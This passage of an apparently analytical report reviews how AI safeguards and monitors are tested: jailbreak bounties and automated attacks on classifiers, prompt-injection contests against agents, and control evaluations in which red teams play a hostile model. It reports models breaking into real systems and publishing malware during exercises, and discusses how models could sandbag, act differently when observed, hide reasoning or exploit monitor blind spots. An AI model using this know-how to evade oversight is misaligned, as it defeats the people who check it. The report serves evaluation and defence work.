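People later attacked a version with two filters that refused only 0.073% of real traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries. A serious weakness is a method that passes on more than five of eight questions, by the same half-detail standard as before. Four of the 13 methods passed on all eight, after an average of 27 hours' work by the participants' own estimates. Human attackers had thus found universal jailbreaks in a usable version of the system, which neither 2025 test had given reason to expect.

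Some attacks hid the request from the input filter, and others made the answer look harmless to the output filter, which read only the answer. Anthropic therefore replaced both filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and answer together. This used 50% more compute, so the developers added a smaller classifier to select which conversations the exchange classifier should check. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on Claude's internal states, and it passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

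| System | Serious weaknesses | Queries | Weaknesses per million queries | Methods passing on all eight questions | Running cost (two filters = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 4 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0 | 27.8 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0 | 3.5 |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are small. Even if the final version were no better than the two separate filters, it would have had at most one weakness about 15% of the time, assuming weaknesses turned up independently. The evidence for the redesign as a whole is stronger. The three later versions together had eight weaknesses in 993,000 queries, less than half the earlier rate, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time.

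The bounty's rules also changed for the last two versions. Anthropic replaced four of the questions, gave participants the old ones with their marking schemes, and raised the top reward to $35,000, all of which should have helped attackers. But Anthropic also stopped charging queries against a fixed credit, and people who can query freely may use more queries for each weakness they find.

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and its one serious weakness took 30 hours to find. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version in 569,000 queries, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper gives only the bounty result for the final version, so it is unclear how that version would fare against the same experts.

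### An automated attack on the first generation

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced that it had automated a successful attack on the first generation of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* assumes a black-box attacker who learns only whether the filter blocked each input. On harmful questions not used to develop the attack, it raised the average score from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with better prompting. The attack took 660,000 queries and cost about $330. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have qualified as a universal jailbreak under its bounty programme. A similar attack on the input filter of OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 75.6% and cost about $210.

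The $330 figure excludes most of the effort. UK AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help. The institute also used accounts that were exempt from bans. An ordinary account that set off the filter so often would probably have lost access long before the attack finished.

Whether the attack refutes Anthropic's claim depends on how the claim is read. Sharma and colleagues reported that their participants had found no universal jailbreak, and that remains true. UK AISI points out that Anthropic designed the classifiers to resist attackers with less skill, less time and smaller budgets. If the claim covers only such attackers, the attack shows its limits without refuting it.

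That defence is only partly convincing. Sharma and colleagues' own definition of a universal jailbreak includes automated ones. More importantly, an unskilled attacker can copy what a skilled one has found. If someone publishes a working attack text, the months needed to develop it no longer protect anyone, at least until the company blocks that text. UK AISI withheld its attack texts and some details of the method to reduce this risk.

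The exemption from bans is a better argument for the defenders. If a company closed each account after 1,000 flagged requests, an attacker who needed 660,000 of them would have to open hundreds of accounts. But much of the protection would then come from the bans, so the developer should include them in the robustness claim and let testers try to get around them. UK AISI recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests, since a filter that checks each conversation separately can't detect a search spread across many of them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both developed countermeasures to this particular attack. Testing those countermeasures will require a new attack designed to get around them.

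### Hours, dollars and queries

By the end of 2025, UK AISI's testers had broken the safeguards of every system they had tried, so a pass or fail result no longer distinguished strong safeguards from weak ones. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, instead compared how long the safeguards took to break. For some models, this time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Testers needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about ten minutes to get other harmful content, probably because developers had put most of their effort into preventing biological misuse.

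These measures can give very different results. UK AISI's attack on the first-generation classifiers amounts to one success in 660,000 queries, or 1.5 per million. By that measure, the first generation looks more than three times as robust as the final version did in Anthropic's bounty. In dollars, it looks very weak, because an automated query cost about a twentieth of a cent. The number of queries therefore hardly matters unless something limits how many an attacker can send. Developers should measure robustness in terms of the resource their expected attackers are likely to run out of first.

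The average time taken by successful attacks can be misleading because it leaves out the time spent by people who gave up. The single universal jailbreak for the exchange classifier took 100 hours, while the one serious weakness in the final version took 30, so the final version looks weaker by this measure. The total time all participants spent per weakness found is more informative. For the final version, that was 1,736 hours, though this figure still depends on how skilled the participants were.

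None of these units measures how much harm a jailbreak allows. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others (Quartz, 2026). The scale has four components: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone can find it. If the first component is zero, so is the overall rating. For example, a jailbreak that let a model find a famous software flaw would have rated highly in 2021, before the flaw became public, but the same output would rate zero today because every scanner now detects the flaw.

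A scale of this kind could help settle disputes that outsiders find hard to judge. Kovacs reports in the trade publication SecurityWeek that when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from that model and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic was assessing its own product, so an agreed scale would be more useful if someone else did the scoring.

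### FAR.AI's leaderboard and minimum standard

Comparing companies' safeguards requires running the same attacks on every model. The research nonprofit FAR.AI ran such a test in July 2026, described in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The team started with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from papers, public code and online forums. They combined these at random into 1,000 jailbreaks and had one experienced red-teamer assemble 500 more.

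The researchers tried each jailbreak on requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and hacking. To save money, they first used eight requests per area, then 24, and dropped any jailbreak that succeeded on fewer than half. They tried the remaining jailbreaks on all 72 requests in the area. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

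| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The last figure comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and is a statistical lower bound. Even if none of 1,000 random jailbreaks works, the true success rate could be as high as about three in a thousand, at 95% confidence. The costs also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating real prices.

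The counts for the weaker models are probably too low, because the automated grader missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a hand-labelled sample and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failures. If those errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to succeed on about 98% of requests for the grader to score it at the required 75%. In biology the grader missed a third of the successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67%. The errors can't be spread quite that evenly, since ten biological jailbreaks for an earlier Grok model did reach 75%. Still, finding no universal biological jailbreaks for a model is weaker evidence of its robustness than it seems.

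This evaluation is static by design. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that search for a weakness by repeatedly querying the target, because they cost too much to run on this scale. UK AISI's attack, which does search this way, cost $330 against an older Anthropic system, so the figure of "over $14,000" for breaking Claude Fable 5 may not hold for every method.

A static test is better suited to the project's other purpose, FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet the standard, a model must resist these widely available jailbreaks and any variants that are easy to discover. Passing is therefore little evidence that a model would withstand a determined attacker. Several companies already use defences that meet the standard, so a model that fails lacks protection its competitors have. People refused by those competitors' models can use it instead.

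The red-teamer's 500 jailbreaks worked much more often than the random ones, but they mostly exploited the same weaknesses. Across ten combinations of model and area, the two sets' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. For the two weaker models, then, low-effort random testing would have shown the developers which areas were most vulnerable.

### Hijacking agents in public

FAR.AI tested models only as chatbots, but the security company Gray Swan tested agents against prompt injection in a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and hide it from the user in its final message.

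Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Participants still beat Opus at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and they beat Gemini in all 37. Gemini's success rate for attackers was therefore 17 times that of Opus, but the number of scenarios in which it was beaten was less than three times as high. The success rate better reflects what a single attempt achieves, while the scenario count better reflects what many persistent attackers achieve together.

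For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks. Some of that rise is repetition, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates and a participant with a working attack could change a few words and score again. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

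These rates aren't estimates of what happens in real use, because participants could see the conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers often lack this information. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* presents such contests as a complement to fixed benchmarks, especially for models that already resist known attacks.

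Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. Attacks that work on the strongest model are therefore a demanding test of the others, even when reused unchanged, but a developer testing a strong model can't rely on attacks collected from weak ones.

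Gemini's result is interesting because Google had tested its models adaptively. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of attack programs that Google DeepMind runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. In the main scenario, the attacker wants an agent to send out private information. The attacker doesn't know that information, so the programs develop each injection on invented data, and the testers score it on data that wasn't used to develop it.

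Shi and colleagues found that small changes to an attack could defeat many defences that had done well on static tests. More capable models were sometimes easier to attack, because they followed the planted instructions better. Training Gemini on attacks made it harder to hijack without noticeably reducing its other abilities. But the researchers do not consider such training sufficient and recommend protections at every level of the system.

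Google used these lessons to improve Gemini 2.5, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro came last in the competition. The training may still have helped, but nobody entered a version without it for comparison. The competition also covered tasks that Google's main scenario did not, such as operating a computer through screenshots, where attacks on Gemini succeeded 16.2% of the time. Without those tasks, it would still have come last, though by less. This result suggests that an adaptive test a company designs and runs itself can still miss many of the attacks that several hundred outsiders will find. Gemini 3 Pro, the next model, did better. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the collected attacks, 16% worked on it, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

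### When layers fail together

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all rely on several layers of protection, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. How much the second layer adds depends on whether the two tend to fail on the same inputs. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of attacks that get past each layer, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the share that gets past both is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

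If two layers of safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. That share rises to 5.5% if the failures have a correlation of 0.5. If the correlation is 1, it is 10%, and the second layer adds nothing.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tried to measure this correlation for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small and weakly protected model from 2023. The safeguards tended to fail on the same harmful requests. But some requests are easier to get answered than others whatever the defence. Two runs of the same attack with no safeguard already had a correlation of 0.62, and none of the 21 pairs of safeguards clearly exceeded that. The experiment therefore can't show whether the safeguards share a weakness or the requests merely differ in difficulty.

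The formula also assumes that both layers receive the same text, but an adaptive attacker writes new text for the stack as a whole. In every comparison precise enough to judge, more attacks succeeded against the assembled stack than the researchers had predicted from testing the layers separately. The stack also refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, when they had predicted 60% from the separate tests.

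Nearly all the protection came from one layer, a guard model that classifies requests and answers. It cut the first attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. One other layer helped slightly and the remaining five made no measurable difference, so a developer who judged the system by its number of layers would have greatly overestimated the protection. A second attacker, a language model that rewrote its own prompts, then got past the guard model 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the first attack's search budget.

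Commercial safeguards are much stronger than these, and some evidence suggests that the right combination helps. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. The probe inside Claude and a separate classifier agreed with each other less than two separate classifiers did, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks. But because the attempts were recorded, nobody had designed them to fool both at once. The bounty on the final version is better evidence because participants had to get past both.

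Attackers can sometimes get past layered safeguards by combining a separate attack on each layer. UK AISI's automated search targeted only the filter. To get past Claude's own refusals, the researchers added a basic human-written jailbreak, which they describe as much easier to find. The two attacks worked together because neither interfered with the other. A tester who examined each layer separately would not have learned this.

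### Testing each new release

In recent reports, companies describe testing their models with both old and new attacks. OpenAI's September 2026 system card (a document describing a model's safety tests) for GPT-6 Astra says that the company checked that the model resists jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, then attacked it with its newest automated red-teaming programs. The first step only shows that known weaknesses have been fixed, while the second can reveal new ones, although OpenAI both built the attacking programs and ran the test.

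OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreaks for hacking requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same area. These results are compatible because OpenAI gives its figures in a discussion of how well the model itself refuses, while FAR.AI attacked the model through OpenAI's public service, where separate filters can also block a request. FAR.AI also counted a jailbreak as universal only if it worked on 75% of requests, so many individual attempts could have succeeded without meeting that threshold.

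Other testing arrangements run between releases. UK AISI tests OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in an ongoing collaboration that OpenAI does not tie to any one launch. The contents list of Anthropic's June 2026 system card includes adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty. Gray Swan held rounds of its competition in June, July and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

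Repeated testing is necessary because a new version of a model can lose protection as well as gain it. Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.3 with its successor, Grok 4.5, and found that the expert's ten universal jailbreaks for biology no longer worked. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

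## Testing oversight when the model itself may be the adversary

AI companies now use their own models to write code, generate training data and help with safety research. A model with that kind of access could use it against the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, treats this as one of three catastrophic risks. It lists eight ways a model might do this, such as planting backdoors in code to help later models or copying its own weights to outside computers. The possible attacker is then the model that the developer is monitoring, and developers can't recruit it through a bounty programme to test their oversight.

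Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Most leading models reason in text before they act, and a second model can read this text and alert someone if it contains, for example, a plan to hide a mistake. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call this a unique opportunity for AI safety, but warn that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

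Control protocols are rules for using a model that may not be trustworthy. They might require a weaker but more trusted model to check every action, or a person to approve the riskiest ones.

### Catch rates on models that hide nothing

Developers often report a monitor's catch rate, the share of known misbehaviour that it flags. This is a static evaluation if the examples come from models that were not trying to hide anything. A model that wanted to avoid detection would try to cause the same harm in a way the monitor is likely to miss. Against such a model, the relevant measure is the worst-case catch rate, the rate for the harmful course of action that the monitor is least likely to flag.

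In tests of image classifiers, the tester limited what the attacker could change, but when the model is the adversary, the range of harmful actions depends on its own abilities. If a new model can do everything its predecessor could and more, the worst-case catch rate of an unchanged monitor cannot rise. The worst-case rate is pessimistic, because a model may not know what the monitor would miss. Still, monitors that did well in early tests have done worse against informed adversaries.

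A monitor can also fail when the model, as far as anyone knows, isn't trying to evade it. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

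Anthropic then checked whether its newer monitors would have caught these incidents. Monitors that can block an action while the model is working caught them reliably. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards caught the others but missed the one with Mythos 5 because they accepted the model's statements that the environment was simulated. Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models had tried to evade oversight. Because it already knew about the incidents when it ran these checks, the successes mainly show that the monitors now cover known failures.

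A catch rate also covers only what the monitor reads. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that Anthropic noticed the break-ins only after similar events at OpenAI prompted it to search its records. That first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed another set, which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

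### Knowledge, skill and motive

A threat model for an outside attacker can describe real people, but when the attacker is the AI model itself, the tester has to assume or simulate its knowledge, skill and motive.

To be cautious, testers should follow Kerckhoffs's principle and assume the model knows how the monitor works. The model may have read descriptions of monitoring methods in its training data, or may find a company's own documentation while working there.

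It is harder to assume a level of skill for the model, because a model with unlimited skill would defeat any monitor, so Anthropic tried to measure it. According to Mowshowitz, the August report presents evidence that current models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions and at choosing when to misbehave.

Testers can simulate a motive by instructing a model to play a saboteur, training one to behave like a saboteur, or giving the part to a person. A model under instruction may not show everything it can do. In a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that it lacked high confidence in its attempts to draw out the model's capacity for deception. This problem did not arise with image classifiers, because an attack program has no stake in the result. A model trying to escape oversight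 would have a reason to do badly when asked to play the attacker, and it might also behave differently whenever it recognised a test. Anthropic's August report lists this change in behaviour among its limitations, along with the possibility that the relevant abilities change suddenly as models grow.

Measurements of a model's ability to evade monitoring go out of date. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that reasoning models had little control over their written reasoning. This supports monitoring, since a model with little control over its reasoning will struggle to keep a plan out of it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* examined what changes this ability. It also examined how well models solve problems without written reasoning, which matters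 because a monitor can't read a harmful plan that a model works out without writing.

Models that were better at predicting text, and models with certain changes to their architecture, did better without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could give a model more control over its reasoning. The researchers call their measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies, but they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up. Catch rates therefore need to be measured again on each new generation of models.

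### Unable to evade, or not trying

A developer can argue that a model cannot evade the monitor, or that it does not try to. Anthropic made these two claims separately in its 2025 pilot report, in its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, and again that August for Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2.

| Report | Claim about ability | Claim about goals and behaviour |
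|---|---|---|
| 2025, Opus 4 | Weak at deception on complex tasks | No consistent dangerous goals |
| February 2026, Opus 4.6 | Unable to undermine the tests of its alignment | No dangerous, coherent goals |
| August 2026, Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Severe misalignment across many situations very unlikely |

Showing that a model can get past a monitor takes different evidence from showing that it tries to. Testers can test ability with an adaptive attack, in which someone tries as hard as possible to get past the monitor. They can find out whether the model tries only by watching what it does when nobody has asked it to attack.

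Each kind of evidence partly depends on the other claim. A test of ability is informative only if the model really tries, which depends on its motives, and a search for attempts is informative only if they would leave visible traces, which depends on how well the model can hide them. A model that was good at hiding its attempts and had a reason to conceal that skill could pass both.

Public benchmarks don't resolve whether a model is an adversary. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks.

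Anthropic's study of the Mythos 5 incident used a method that doesn't rely entirely on what a model writes. The researchers edited the evidence available to the model and restarted it from points in the recording. If the model had acted as it did because it believed it was in a simulation, signs that the environment was real should have changed its behaviour. Making those signs clearer had no meaningful effect until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point the model stopped. Anthropic had first attributed the incidents to Claude believing that the targets were part of the simulation. It now regrets making such strong claims based on the model's own statements.

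Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Its answers were inconsistent overall, so this is weak evidence of concealment. But it is a reason to be careful about inferring how a model behaves unobserved from how it behaves when it expects to be observed.

Much of the August report depends on the claim about covert capabilities. Anthropic divides the risk into several kinds of misalignment and treats each as a product of three factors:

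$$\text{risk}=\sum_i P_i\times H_i\times U_i$$

where *P*ᵢ is the probability that a kind of misalignment occurs, *H*ᵢ the harm to expect if it does, and *U*ᵢ the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The estimate of *P* relies on not having seen such misalignment, and the estimate of *U* relies partly on monitors. If models are better at hiding than Anthropic believes, both estimates are too low at once. Suppose Anthropic put *P* at 1% and *U* at 10%, and the true values were 5% and 50%. Neither estimate would be off by more than a factor of five, but the risk would be 25 times as high as calculated. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic itself accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

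### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with the August report, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from Anthropic's July models was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not the quality of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

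That last doubt matters most when judging a monitor. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. If Anthropic's methods always gave a low estimate when the risk was low, but also gave one 80% of the time when it was high, a low estimate should reduce the reader's 10% only to about 8%. If the methods missed a high risk just 5% of the time, it should reduce it to about 0.6%. Zimmermann and colleagues used planted weaknesses to measure how often an attack on an image classifier missed a flaw that was certainly there. Nobody has a comparable figure for a company's whole case that its models are safe.

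Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so outsiders who had only that version would probably have judged the monitoring too favourably.

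METR (2026) had already raised some of these doubts in its March review of the report on Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but questioned whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, since they had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic later discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during a test in January. This doesn't contradict METR's remark, which was about public use, but a lack of known incidents is reassuring only to the extent that someone has looked for them. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to the hacking incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

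A safety argument that relies on a model's limited capability also weakens as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. They measured mostly software work, and skill at evading a monitor may grow faster or slower. But a developer who relies on what models cannot do has to keep checking, and evaluators may disagree about whether a model has crossed a given capability threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which METR had much more access, agrees that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk. However, it considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, while Anthropic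 believed they had not.

### Control evaluations depend on their red team

The pattern of passing static tests and then failing against adaptive attacks applies less well to control protocols, because researchers designed control evaluations around a red team from the start. One team writes the protocol, and another plays the untrusted model and tries to do harm without getting caught. These evaluations therefore include an adaptive attack, but a weak or poorly informed red team can miss ways to defeat the protocol.

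METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a red-teamer spent three weeks at Anthropic playing a hostile Claude as part of the assessment. The task was to find a way to start a rogue deployment, in which a model runs without the company's permission, and to avoid detection. METR (2026) concluded that agents of that period could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, but expected this to change within months.

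A human stand-in for the model is useful as long as the person is the better strategist, because a protocol that stops a stronger adversary should usually stop a weaker one too. That inference no longer holds once models overtake the red team. Three weeks is also short, given that UK AISI spent months developing its automated attack on Anthropic's filters, which are only one part of a larger system.

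The red team's scope also matters. In April 2026, Anthropic corrected a risk update on Claude Mythos Preview to clarify that red-teamers had attacked one key component of the system that monitors training, not the full system. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system with several automated layers, followed by a human response. OpenAI tests the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and red-teaming, and audits its internal traffic. The recorded incidents are a static test, and the value of the simulated attacks depends on what the people simulating them know and can do.

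Repeated attempts can help the defender when the model itself is the adversary, although they help the attacker in jailbreaking, where one success is enough. Anthropic argues that a model would need to take many harmful actions to cause most kinds of catastrophe, and that catching one would probably be enough to stop it. If a monitor has a 50% chance of catching each harmful action, independently of the others, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one of five.

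The actions may not be independent, though. Suppose the monitor always catches half the possible kinds of action and never catches the other half. Its average catch rate is still 50%, but a model that repeats one kind of action, chosen at random, has a 50% chance of never getting caught, however often it acts. A model that knows which kinds the monitor misses will never get caught. A red team should therefore look for misses that it can repeat, and report the catch rate for each kind of action.

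## Which norms would have caught each failure sooner

Schwinn and Geisler broke the white-box claim for Circuit Breakers less than two months after it was published. Neural Cleanse came out in 2019, but Qiu and colleagues didn't point out until 2022 that it can never flag a classifier with two categories, although this follows from its formula. To judge whether a failure could have been found sooner, we can ask what the developers' first test left out, whether the tools to include it existed, and whether including it would have been enough to expose the failure.

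For thirteen claims that failed, the table shows which norms would have caught the failure sooner. Tailoring an attack means making it adaptive. Checking a test means running its attack for longer, loosening the limits or planting a known weakness, then seeing whether the result is what a working test would give.

| Defence | Claimed | Failure shown | Norm the first test omitted | Did the tools exist? | Would it have sufficed? |
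|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse (backdoor detection) | 2019 | 2022 | Check the test | Yes | Yes |
| k-Winners-Take-All (images) | 2019 | 2020 | Tailor the attack; use different methods | Yes | Yes |
| Ensemble diversity (images) | 2019 | 2020 | Check the test; use different methods | Yes | Yes |
| SPECTRE (backdoor detection) | 2021 | 2022 | Tailor the attack | Partly | Only with a new attack |
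| ANP and similar methods (backdoor removal) | 2021–24 | 2024 | Choose the right goal | Yes | Yes |
| RMU (unlearning), against altered inputs | March 2024 | September 2024 | Tailor the attack; choose the right goal | Mostly | Probably |
| Circuit Breakers, white-box attackers | June 2024 | July 2024 | Check the test | Yes | Yes |
| Circuit Breakers, ordinary text | June 2024 | October 2025 | Tailor the attack | Partly | Only with great effort |
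| Sabre (images) | 2024 | 2024 | Check the test | Yes | Yes |
| Spotlighting, PIGuard, MetaSecAlign (prompt injection) | 2024–25 | October 2025 | Tailor the attack | Yes | Yes |
| JBShield (jailbreaks) | 2025 | 2026 | Choose the right goal; release the code | Yes | Yes |
| Constitutional Classifiers, practical version | 2025 | 2026 | Attack the system people will use | Yes | Yes, after many hours |
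| Constitutional Classifiers, automated attack | 2025 | 2026 | None | No | No |

The last two columns are judgements, and they are generous because the right test looks obvious once someone knows how a defence failed. The cases also come from published breaks, so they exclude defences that survived and those that nobody re-tested. Monitoring has no row because companies have mostly claimed that their models pose a low risk, not that a monitor would withstand a particular attacker.

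### Cases where a known method would have been enough

In eight of the thirteen cases, the developers could have found the problem with an existing attack method. Some would have needed to change its objective, while others only needed to run it properly.

The clearest example is Sabre, a defence for image classifiers that IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, accepted for publication. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), correcting one line of the test code reduced Sabre's measured robustness from the claimed figure of over 90% to 0%. Sabre was the second defence in two years that the conference had accepted despite clear signs of a faulty test.

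JBShield's developers attacked their own filter, so a rule that only required an adaptive test would not have helped. Their attacks must have been poorly aimed or poorly run. Better ones were available, since *Revisiting JBShield* credits Bailey and colleagues with having already defeated similar defences. Those attacks were designed to produce a harmful answer and harmless-looking internal states at the same time.

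RMU is a less certain case. Its developers used GCG with its usual goal. Łucki and colleagues succeeded with a different goal, but they also built on a newer search program that appeared in July 2024, four months after RMU. RMU's developers could have given GCG the new goal, but it is unclear whether that would have worked.

Developers of the prompt-injection defences could have taken the even simpler step of spending an afternoon trying to hijack their own agents by hand. Participants in the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran beat every scenario without knowing which defence was in place.

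### Cases that needed wider access than the developers had assumed

The attacks that recovered the most knowledge from models treated with RMU changed the model's internal states or trained it further. RMU's developers had claimed resistance only to black-box attacks and had stated that threat model, so their test followed the norms in this respect.

Min and colleagues revived supposedly removed backdoors by retraining the cleaned models, though they concede that a real attacker usually can't change a victim's weights. Five months earlier, *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) had reported that backdoors lie dormant in cleaned models, and that an attacker can reactivate them by altering the input, without changing the weights. The attack worked with white-box and black-box access, though less well when the defender added noise to each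 query.

The developers of these methods checked whether the original trigger still worked, but they needed to check whether the backdoor was still there. They could have tested this in minutes, without special tools, by retraining the model on a few triggered pictures. There were already signs of the problem in the results that Sha and colleagues published in 2022.

### Cases that took new methods or long effort

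SPECTRE claimed to find nearly all poisoned images with very few false alarms. Several groups had already designed attacks to hide poisoned images from this kind of detector, but their attackers controlled the whole training process, while SPECTRE's threat model allowed control of only a small part of the data. A 2021 attack that respected this limit made poisoned images harder to separate from clean ones, but an improved detector still found them all.

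Qi and colleagues had to invent a new attack. One part of it dated from 2017, when other researchers used it to fool human inspectors, but nobody had combined it with the other parts. With a checklist, SPECTRE's developers would have known to attempt such an attack, but not how to do it.

The text-only claim for Circuit Breakers lasted sixteen months, until Nasr and colleagues defeated it with an attacking model that few developers could have afforded to train. Skilled people might have defeated it sooner. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study from August 2024 in which people got past defences of this general type over several turns of conversation.

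Anthropic's first bounty tested a version of its filters that refused too much to be usable, and people later found universal jailbreaks for a practical version. Testing the practical version from the start would probably have revealed the weakness, but only with hundreds of participants. No norm would have made UK AISI's automated attack on the filters available sooner, because the institute spent months inventing it.

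### Ranking the norms

| Norm | Failures it would have caught | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tailor the attack | 5, two of them only with a new attack or great effort | Days to months |
| Check the test | 4 | Hours to days |
| Choose the right goal | 3 | Little, once someone sees the problem |
| Use different methods | 2 | Computing time and some programming |
| Attack the system people will use | 1 | Thousands of hours for commercial safeguards |
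| Release the code | 1 | Little for research, more for companies |

Tailoring and checking together cover nine of the thirteen cases. Tailoring catches one more case than checking, but checking takes much less work and is useful even to a developer who can't think of a better attack, so developers should do it first. Only Zimmermann and colleagues directly measured what such a check would have caught, and the weaknesses they planted exposed eleven of thirteen inadequate evaluations.

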